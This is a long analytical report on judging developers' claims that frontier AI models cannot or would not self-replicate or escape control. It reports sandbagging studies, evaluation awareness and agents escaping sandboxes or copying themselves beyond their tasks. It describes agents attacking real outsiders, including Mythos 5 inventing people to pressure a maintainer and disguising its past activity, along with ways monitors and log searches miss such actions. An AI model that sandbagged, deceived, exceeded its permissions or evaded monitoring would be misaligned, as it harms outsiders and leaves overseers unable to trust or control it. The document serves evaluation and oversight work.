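A model may also perform worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Frontier models can do this when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an experiment in which models were given a target score, and those that followed instructions best were also better at suppressing their performance. There is much less evidence that models do this unprompted, and in December 2025 AISI reported no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging.

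That fits an earlier search of AISI's own records. Bloom and Cooney report in *White Box Control at UK AISI* that colleagues had a language model read 2,700 transcripts of agents' test runs from January to March 2025. It flagged 12 as possible sandbagging, all false alarms. The same monitor had caught 84% of planted cases, but the planted agents were told to be open about the flaws they introduced, so it would probably miss more from an agent that kept quiet about them. The models are also old by now. The search did find some evaluation awareness, meaning that a model could tell it was being tested. In a RepliBench task about obtaining computing power, this led an agent to try to get credit without doing the work.

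Models have become good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Because Li and colleagues asked the question directly, the scores do not show how often a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody asks, or whether it then behaves differently.

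An agent told to copy itself around a small isolated network has plenty of clues that it is in a test, so a checker should assume that it knows. This awareness invalidates a failure only if it lowered the agent's score.

Sandbagging is difficult to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one AISI team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions, and another team had to identify them. With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it classified two correctly. Random guessing would get two or fewer right half the time. Five models are too few to measure a detection rate, but the exercise gives no reason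 to trust a developer who says that it looked for sandbagging and found none.

AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* found that examining only the models' outputs was largely ineffective. Measuring activity inside the models was more promising but produced false alarms. Training was the most useful, since a single correct demonstration of a test task restored full performance in every deliberately underperforming model. But training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not show which models had been underperforming.

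To assess an inability argument, the checker needs to establish what the model could do, but not whether it was hiding anything. If the model still fails after training on a successful example, both sandbagging and lack of practice become less likely explanations. If it succeeds, the inability argument fails regardless of why the model failed earlier, at least when the people of concern can train the model.

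Training still isn't guaranteed to reveal hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues used models built to underperform, whose ability may be easier to restore than that of models that underperform for reasons of their own. Their tasks also had clear right answers, and a good demonstration of a long replication task would be much harder to write. Later results are mixed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that, on eleven test models, did as well as training, which gives checkers a second way to look for hidden ability. But *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning recovered little of the hidden ability in some models. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that models trained to underperform could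 also resist reinforcement learning meant to restore their ability.

Training can also fail for more ordinary reasons. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* notes that copying human demonstrations may hold a model back if it would do the task best in a way no human would, and that the model may need more examples than the tester has.

When a frontier model fails a test, present evidence suggests that too small a budget or a broken test is a more likely explanation than sandbagging, so a checker with limited time should look for those first. This order could change as models get better at recognising tests. If the developer allows training, one round on successful runs is worthwhile because it addresses both weak elicitation and sandbagging.

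### How long a negative result lasts

Developers' re-testing rules vary. According to METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks, Microsoft promised to reassess models at least every six months, while Naver, a South Korean company, aimed to do so every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. The EU Code requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. In its framework, OpenAI calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", which is a good reason to set an expiry date for any judgement based on one.

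At the current pace, models can improve a lot in six months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that models' time horizon on hacking tasks (at 80% reliability) was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate. At the faster rate, the horizon grows 2.4-fold in six months instead of 1.7-fold. Replication ability can improve even faster, as the Palisade team's results showed for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which were released three months apart.

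The doubling time describes new models, but an existing model can also become more capable in use. AISI found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the leading models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. This sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month rate, and anyone who pays for the tokens can have it immediately. Improved scaffolds and fine-tuning may add more. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that people have brought out hidden abilities in models, "sometimes long after initial release".

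A safety margin is meant to cover such improvements. Suppose a developer measures a horizon of 5 hours and believes that dangerous self-replication would need at least 20. The margin is two doublings, and new models would close that gap in 9.4 months at the faster rate or 16 months at the slower one. But if the developer tested with a small budget, and a larger one would raise the result sevenfold, the true horizon is already 35 hours and there is no margin. Elicitation has to come before the margin, because otherwise the margin may only make up for a poor measurement.

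A success rate of zero does not show how far a model is from succeeding, because a model that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first. An easier test, such as one that starts the agent halfway through the task, can show this. If the model succeeds with one hint, the developer should expect somebody else to supply that hint.

A mistake is harder to correct when the weights are open. If a closed model turns out to be able to replicate with a new scaffold, its developer can restrict the model, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it. A developer of an open-weight model can re-test it and warn people, but cannot recall the copies they have downloaded. Such a developer should test a fine-tuned version at a large budget before release, and set a margin wide enough to cover the improvements other people could make while the weights remain in circulation. Results from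 closed models give some advance notice, since AISI estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

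## Checking that a model would not try and could not get out

Claude Opus 4.6 set up a working copy of another model in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, so Anthropic can hardly argue that the model is unable to do this. A judgement that such a model is unlikely to self-replicate dangerously has to rest mainly on its propensity, its containment or both. A checker needs to know what the model does when nobody tells it to replicate, and what it could do from the computers it has access to.

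### Tests in which nobody asks the model to replicate

The most detailed published test of unprompted replication is *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The study placed agents on a cluster running Kubernetes, software that spreads services over a group of machines and starts or stops copies of them. Each agent was one of these services and had permission to manage them. The instructions never mentioned copying. The study tested 18 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, and ran each of the resulting 21 configurations ten times in each of two scenarios.

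In the heavy-load scenario, the agent had to bring the load on its service back to a healthy level, which took three running copies. In the removal scenario, an automated process repeatedly removed copies of the service to free resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Zhang and colleagues counted this task as complete only if the agent set up a new group of copies separate from the shrinking one, which they call an escape. Their main measure is the overuse rate, the share of trials in which the agent made more copies than the task needed.

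| Model | Overuse under heavy load | Overuse under removal | Escape under removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In 14 of the 21 sets, overuse occurs in at least half the trials of at least one of the two scenarios, but only one set, for Qwen3-32B, reaches that level in both. Good behaviour in one situation is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in another. For example, a developer who had tested Claude Sonnet 4 only under heavy load would have judged it restrained.

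Zhang and colleagues also conclude that written reasoning makes models more cautious, but the evidence is weak. Under heavy load, it consists of differences of two trials in ten. For the removal scenario, two of the study's tables give opposite results for Qwen3-32B.

The same laboratory covers self-replication in its broader risk reports. The first version, from July 2025, listed it among seven areas of risk. The February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a scenario with persistent threats of termination and covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its introduction describes countermeasures for hacking, persuasion, deception and agents that change themselves for the worse, but none for replication.

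### Intent or ordinary task-solving

A human engineer would also start more copies of an overloaded service, and in the heavy-load scenario an agent could not complete the task without doing so. Qwen2.5-72B started an average of 6.6 new copies per trial when two would have been enough, but the instructions did not specify a number, and the extra copies may reflect poor judgement or a deliberate safety margin.

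In the removal scenario, the instructions told the agent that its "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available, so an agent that escaped was doing its job, even though the scenario looks more like self-preservation and Zhang and colleagues describe it that way. The agent also used permissions it already had, and every copy stayed on the cluster. When the agent ran on a closed model, its copies contained only its software and settings, and still called the same model on the developer's servers.

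A variant of the heavy-load scenario is more informative because its instructions forbade the agent to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources, so copying broke a rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never copied itself, while o4-mini did so in two of ten trials, Qwen3-32B in nine and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten. (The study's text describes the Claude models as complying perfectly, but its table contradicts this for Claude Sonnet 4.) The rule was hard to interpret, because an agent consumes resources just by running. When the researchers added a threat to shut down an agent that failed, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. They see this as a sign that survival pressure can override a restriction, but one extra trial could easily be chance.

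A checker could separate intent from task-solving with a few comparisons:

- Overload an ordinary web service instead of the agent's own. If the agent makes surplus copies just as often, the surplus is no evidence of self-preservation.
- Threaten the agent with shutdown without giving it a duty to stay available.
- Offer another remedy, such as asking the operator for help, and set a clear limit on copies.

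Replication without permission can be unsafe even if the model has no harmful intent. Zhang and colleagues note that individual developers and small teams often give agents this kind of direct access, and mention a misconfigured agent that kept adding copies on a user's cluster. A developer's claim that a model would not replicate should therefore cover any replication without permission, whatever the reason.

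### A model that attacked outsiders to finish its task

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 broke much more serious limits while trying to complete a task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

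No model copied itself, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's follow-up experiments in full, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) summarises them. The researchers resumed the task from just before the attack, with simulated tools, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the information accumulated, Mythos 5 more often answered, when questioned separately, that the attack would harm a real person, but it still went on attacking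 in every sample. When explicitly told not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor test of propensity.

Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given in runs where it did not |
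| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack when doing so is easy. The checker therefore has to find out why a model held back.

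The low rates for newer Anthropic models may also partly reflect evaluation awareness, because those models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, which makes its 32% rate hard to interpret. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI tested the model before its public release, so an outside body can do this kind of check in time to influence a release.

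Results also depend heavily on who designs the scenario. In an assessment dated 9 September, Anthropic reported simulations based on similar incidents in its own testing. In one of them, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Those two newer models scored 1% or less in AISI's exercises. A developer could quote either figure accurately, so a checker should ask for all the scenarios tried, not only the one in the safety report.

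Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. A similar design would suit tests of replication. The model would get a hard task that would be easier with a copy of itself on an outside machine, and the instructions would clearly forbid such copies. No published test appears to do this.

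### What a containment claim has to specify

A sentence such as "the model is securely contained" is too vague to check. The developer should state:

- which machines the claim covers, including test environments that contractors and government evaluators run;
- which permissions agents have on those machines, meaning what they can read, which outside addresses they can reach, what they can spend and whether they can start other agents;
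- whose weights the developer is protecting, since an agent may be able to reach another model's weights but not its own;
- what counts as getting out, whether weights leaving, an agent acting on an outside system, or both;
- who would notice a breach, how quickly, and what they could still stop by then.

For example, a developer might claim that no agent using the model, on the developer's machines or a contractor's, can read the model's weights or contact an address outside a fixed list. It might also claim that staff will stop any run within ten minutes if it does either. A single counterexample would refute any of these claims, and one can be false while the others are true.

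### Where boundaries failed in 2026

Five sets of disclosures between July and October 2026 concern agents that affected outside systems during testing or internal use.

| Disclosure | Internet access the testers intended | What went wrong | What the agents reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 21 July | None | Agents got out of a sealed sandbox through an unknown flaw | Systems belonging to Hugging Face |
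| Anthropic, 30 July and 9 September | None | A testing partner's environment had an open connection by mistake | Outside systems, in four incidents |
| AISI, 4 August | Full access | Nothing limited what agents did with the connection, and nobody was watching live | An open-source project and the people around it |
| Meta, 5 August | None | A testing error opened a connection | Another organisation's systems |
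| Anthropic, 9 October | Some access to live websites | Claude worked around restrictions or submitted a form it should not have | Real websites, some of them run by US government agencies |

Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an incident involving a Google model. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who objects to treating the summer's cases as one kind of failure. Only OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment. He thinks the failure the cases share is that "they weren't being monitored".

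OpenAI's case is direct evidence that a sandbox can fail against a capable model. In the Anthropic, AISI and Meta cases, the connection was already open, so those cases are not direct evidence of this, but they do undermine a developer's claim to know which connections its agents have. AISI states that none of its agents tried to break out or attack the institute's own systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular.

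One of Anthropic's incidents is also relevant to ability. Mythos 5 had been told that it had no internet access, but it obtained an account on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Getting accounts and running code on other people's machines are both steps towards replication, and the model did both on the real internet rather than with a simulated provider. It did not install a model on any of the machines, so the incident is not evidence that it could have produced a working copy.

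Anthropic first attributed these incidents to the models believing the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite plenty of evidence against it, and that it should not have relied on what they wrote about their own beliefs. It still found that the models had pursued only their assigned tasks and had not tried to hide evidence. That finding does not extend to the AISI case, in which Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public.

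The October cases are milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and evading limits on its tool for reading web pages. Anthropic calls the impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That protects outsiders during those evaluations, but not during other internal work, where some of the behaviour also occurred.

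### Auditing the boundary and attacking it

A security audit establishes which people and programs can reach the weights and the outside world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. An auditor would check these claims against the actual settings and access lists. Written policies are not enough, because in the July incidents the documentation and prompts described a sealed environment that did not exist. Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Its own review also found faulty sandbox settings that models had used, though without compromising anything outside.

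An audit should cover what an agent can learn as well as what it can do. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out AISI's name, an operator's identity and a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Red-teaming goes further than an audit because the developer pays skilled people to try to break the boundary. One of the outside reviews described in the next section placed a red-teamer inside Anthropic. Models can do some of this work too. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* reports that an early version of the model escaped when told to try, then published details of its escape online without being asked. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have the model attack its sandbox under close supervision before they start their evaluations, ideally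 inside a second sandbox with no internet connection.

A red team that gets through shows that the containment claim is false as it stands, but a failed attempt has the same weaknesses as any other failed test. A red team might have two weeks, while agents in a large evaluation get thousands of runs, so the report should state how much time, computing power and inside knowledge the attackers had. The attackers' goal should also match the claim, because a team that tries only to steal weights does not test whether an agent can reach the internet.

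### Limits on outgoing data

Limiting how fast data can leave makes stealing a large model slow. The table shows how long an uninterrupted transfer would take at a steady rate, using the sizes given earlier.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A closed model with 5 trillion parameters | 10 terabytes | 93 days | 22 hours |
| The largest open-weight model in Air and colleagues' experiments | 119 gigabytes | 26 hours | 16 minutes |
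| An agent made of text files | 50 kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second |

At the lower rate, defenders would have three months to notice the theft of the largest model, or about 23 days if a thief compressed its weights to four bits per parameter. The limit does not stop an agent made of text files from getting out. It also does not stop an agent from making an outside machine download an open-weight model, because that data never crosses the developer's boundary. To block both routes, the developer has to restrict which addresses agents can contact.

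The checker should therefore ask what the limit is, whether it applies to each account or to the whole system, and what happened when somebody tried to exceed it. A per-account limit is much weaker if an agent can use a hundred accounts.

### Monitoring, logs and the time to detection

Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the three incidents it had studied in depth, and an outside checker could do the same. Its new monitors, which watch a run live and can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. The misuse filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and a separate filter for autonomous coding agents would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it classified the environment as simulated. A checker should therefore prefer monitors that also examine network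 traffic and actions, and should test them on known incidents, because a developer's description of a monitor is not evidence that it works.

Reviewing logs can find what live monitoring missed, but only in the logs that somebody searches. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and overlooked a group that also had internet access. A fourth incident, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a scan that catches only 47% of cases would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). AISI had also searched around 40,000 transcripts from its past work when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in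 UK cyber test*.

A very low rate of incidents in logs can still mean many incidents. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. That could mean up to 200 transfers in 100 million completions. The reported rate also includes only the transfers that the monitoring recognised.

The detection times are the most worrying part of this record for replication risk. The unsanctioned actions at AISI took place between 25 and 28 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of the 28th. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic found its January incident about seven months after it happened, and it found the three it disclosed on 30 July because OpenAI's announcement had prompted a search.

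Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy. At that rate, an agent with three days and enough suitable machines could have made a chain of more than 70 copies before anyone looked, and stopping the original run would not have stopped the copies. Even without replicating, one of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions on the public internet that later agents found and used. A developer's promise to shut a model down quickly therefore needs to be supported by measurements of the time from the first unsanctioned action to the alert and the time from the alert to the shutdown of the last affected machine. AISI's one-hour figure covers only the machines AISI controlled.

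## Two outside reviews carried out in 2026

METR published two reviews in 2026 that show what an outside checker can establish with different kinds of access. The first tested AI agents used inside four companies to see what unauthorized actions they could take without being caught or stopped. The second examined whether the argument in one section of Anthropic's safety report supported its conclusion. Neither review was about self-replication, so a developer that cites one as evidence about replication has to explain how it is relevant.

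### Rogue deployments inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

A rogue deployment can run entirely on the developer's own computers, and the agents don't have to copy any weights if they can use a model that the company is already running. The company can end such a deployment by shutting down its machines. Self-replication on outside computers requires a working copy of a model on a machine that the developer does not control. It doesn't have to be rogue, since the agents in Air and colleagues' experiments replicated because the researchers told them to. The two overlap if a rogue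 deployment sends weights out of the company or sets up another model elsewhere.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public details it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. Because METR was assessing companies rather than particular products, it could include models that no customer had access to.

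### Means, motive and opportunity

METR grouped its evidence under means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether agents might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

To assess means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Agents completed software projects that take human experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says that Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance when judging 32 plans for undermining the company's oversight, half of them effective. If they got exactly half right, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 66%,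 which rules out reliable judgement but leaves room for some skill.

Another test gave Claude Opus 4.7 internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of its four runs. The published replication tests left out earning money, so this result helps fill that gap, but four failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 53%. An agent with $5,000 also has little immediate need to earn, because a single data-centre chip costs $1 to $2 an hour and the money would keep a small model running on one for 104 to 208 days.

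The main evidence for motive was that agents cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. In another case, it was told to use a particular OpenAI model, but the account had run out of credit, so it searched online for a free AI service and used that instead. Developers usually limit an agent's computing power, so an agent could have a reason to take more just to finish its task.

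METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and artificial demonstrations, and relied more on incidents from safety reports, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent overstepped its instructions and how much it concealed. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This matters for replication because an agent that takes computing power to finish a task may have no reason to keep copies of itself running afterwards.

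On opportunity, METR found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. It thought monitoring the agents' written reasoning would probably work, because the most capable models could not do long reasoning without writing it down. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring got past it with modest effort, but estimated that a misaligned model would be caught within days or, at most, weeks.

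As of May, Anthropic and OpenAI required a second person to approve access to model weights, according to 80,000 Hours. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, while Meta had none as far as the programme knew. An agent that inherits one employee's permissions could therefore start an unauthorised job at Anthropic without being able to take the weights.

### Small deployments but not robust ones

METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but could not have made them highly robust. According to its *Progress Report*, the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

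METR had to show that all three factors were plausible to support the first part of this verdict, but only that one was missing to support the second, and it argued that the agents lacked the means. The second, reassuring part is therefore an inability argument, which depends on how well METR elicited the agents' abilities and on how long the result holds. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. If models' time horizon on hacking tasks kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would have grown about three and a half times between the end of the assessment and early December.

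The finding about robustness also assumes that the company is looking for the deployment. It gives little reassurance about a deployment nobody has noticed, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January 2026 incident.

80,000 Hours introduces METR's report by saying that models now have the means, motive and opportunity. This is a stronger claim than METR's, because it omits the word "plausibly". A checker should keep METR's wording, since the report is evidence that a company could not rule out a small rogue deployment, but not evidence that one had happened.

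### The limits that METR listed

METR says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and gives several reasons:

- A company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise their information. METR told readers about this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
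- METR wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies. This affected the design of the pilot and made METR slower to object to redactions.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The companies' right to leave silently could have biased the sample. Four stayed to the end, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and then left because its results were bad. A finding that holds for all four may therefore not hold for the industry.

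The lack of comparisons is a greater problem for someone checking one developer. If the report describes a weakness without naming the company, the checker cannot tell whether it affects that developer's judgement. The private reports would be more useful, and a developer that relies on METR's findings could offer to show the checker its own report.

On the other hand, the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR had less independence in 2025, when OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The working relationships also did not prevent the report from reaching a conclusion that none of the four companies would have wanted to advertise, although those relationships may have softened the details.

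### The argument in Anthropic's Risk Report

The second review concerns a 186-page safety report that Anthropic published in August 2026, covering February to July. One section, "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

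Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its reasoning easier to check than most safety reports do, because it divides the argument into eight numbered claims.

| Anthropic's claims | Type of argument | Bearing on self-replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | The model cannot | Limited, because a copy on an unwatched machine has less need to hide |
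| 2–4. Expected harm is low from known misalignment and from unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations. Severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely | The model would not | Relevant only if nobody tells the model to replicate |
| 5–6. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the first two kinds of misalignment, and "somewhat likely" to do so for the third | The model would not succeed | Relevant to escape from Anthropic's computers, less so to copies already outside |
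| 7–8. The threat modelling is sufficient, and the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Nothing important is missing | Depends on whether the pathways include replication |

A checker can see from the structure of the third claim alone that its strength depends on how independent its supporting claims are. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but calls it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in each of the four supporting claims. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the chance of such misalignment starts at 50%, and each independent reason cuts the odds to a third. One reason lowers the chance to 25%, and four lower it to about 1%. But if the four overlap enough to count as only two independent reasons, the chance is 10%.

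Anthropic's reasons could easily overlap. They draw on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained the current models, and an alignment assessment of them. If Anthropic's tests all miss the same problem, that could affect most of these reasons at once. A checker should ask how much the conclusion would weaken if one type of test were unreliable.

### What METR concluded about it

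Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had less material than METR (2026) had for its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, when METR received other materials as well as an unredacted report. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR did not change any of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

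METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would have produced a rating of "low" even when the risk was higher, the rating is weak evidence that the risk is low.

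The reason for a low risk rating affects how long it will last. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that a capable model would try, and a 50% chance that it would then get past weak monitoring. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If the chance that the next model is capable rises to 90%, the overall risk rises to 4.5%. With monitoring that stops 90% of attempts, it would be 0.9%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a company that relies on its models' limited abilities has to improve its safeguards before those abilities grow.

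Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They did not change METR's best guess about the overall risk, but they made safeguards a less convincing explanation for that level of risk. Someone who read only the public evidence would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. METR partly corrected this by telling readers that the withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker, without describing them.

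Anthropic concedes some of these points in its own report. The limitations section warns that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that relevant abilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale. It also says that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anthropic and METR therefore disagree mainly about how much confidence the evidence allows, and less about what could be wrong.

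### What each review checked

| | Frontier Risk Report | Review of Anthropic's Risk Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked directly | The abilities of internal models, cheating in METR's own tasks, and part of Anthropic's monitoring | Whether the internal report supports its conclusion |
| Taken on trust | How the companies use and monitor agents, how their models are built, and which incidents they chose to disclose | The test results, incidents and safeguards that the report describes |
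| Could the developer stop publication? | No, although it could withdraw its own information | Yes |
| Main reason for reassurance | Agents could not keep a deployment going against a determined company | The models had limited capabilities |
| Evidence about replication on outside computers | Indirect | Very indirect |

The *Frontier Risk Report* relied on the companies most heavily when assessing opportunity. METR could draw on its researcher's work inside Anthropic, but it depended much more on what the other three companies said about their monitoring. Its confidence in monitoring models' written reasoning also depended partly on information about the models' architecture and on the companies' assurances that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR tested this in part by measuring how well models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning.

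In the October review, METR could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning by reading the report, but not errors in the data, such as an overlooked incident. Outside checks can still uncover such errors indirectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the overlooked January incident because it was collecting transcripts to share with METR.

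### Applying the findings to self-replication

Agents that cannot survive a determined investigation inside the company might still survive outside it, so the *Frontier Risk Report* would not support a developer's argument that they are too careless to do so. The company owns its machines, keeps the logs and can devote its whole security team to one intruder, whereas a copy outside might run on a household device that nobody inspects, and no single organisation can shut down every machine there.

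Conversely, the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is not evidence that the same agents could spread across the internet. Agents inside an AI company start with an employee's permissions, plenty of computing power and models that already work. Outside the company, they would have to obtain these themselves.

The evidence about specific abilities carries over better. Poor judgement and weak stealth should make copies survive for less time when defenders are looking for them, wherever the copies run. Skill at long software projects with clear feedback should help an agent install and start a model, since the agent can check whether the copy answers. This fits Air and colleagues' finding that Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month METR's assessment began, usually produced a working copy on an undefended machine.

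The October review supports even less, because METR agreed only as a best guess that the risk was low, and that risk was of catastrophic harm from misalignment as a whole. A checker would still need Anthropic's assessment of the self-exfiltration pathway and evidence on whether agents can set up other models on outside machines.

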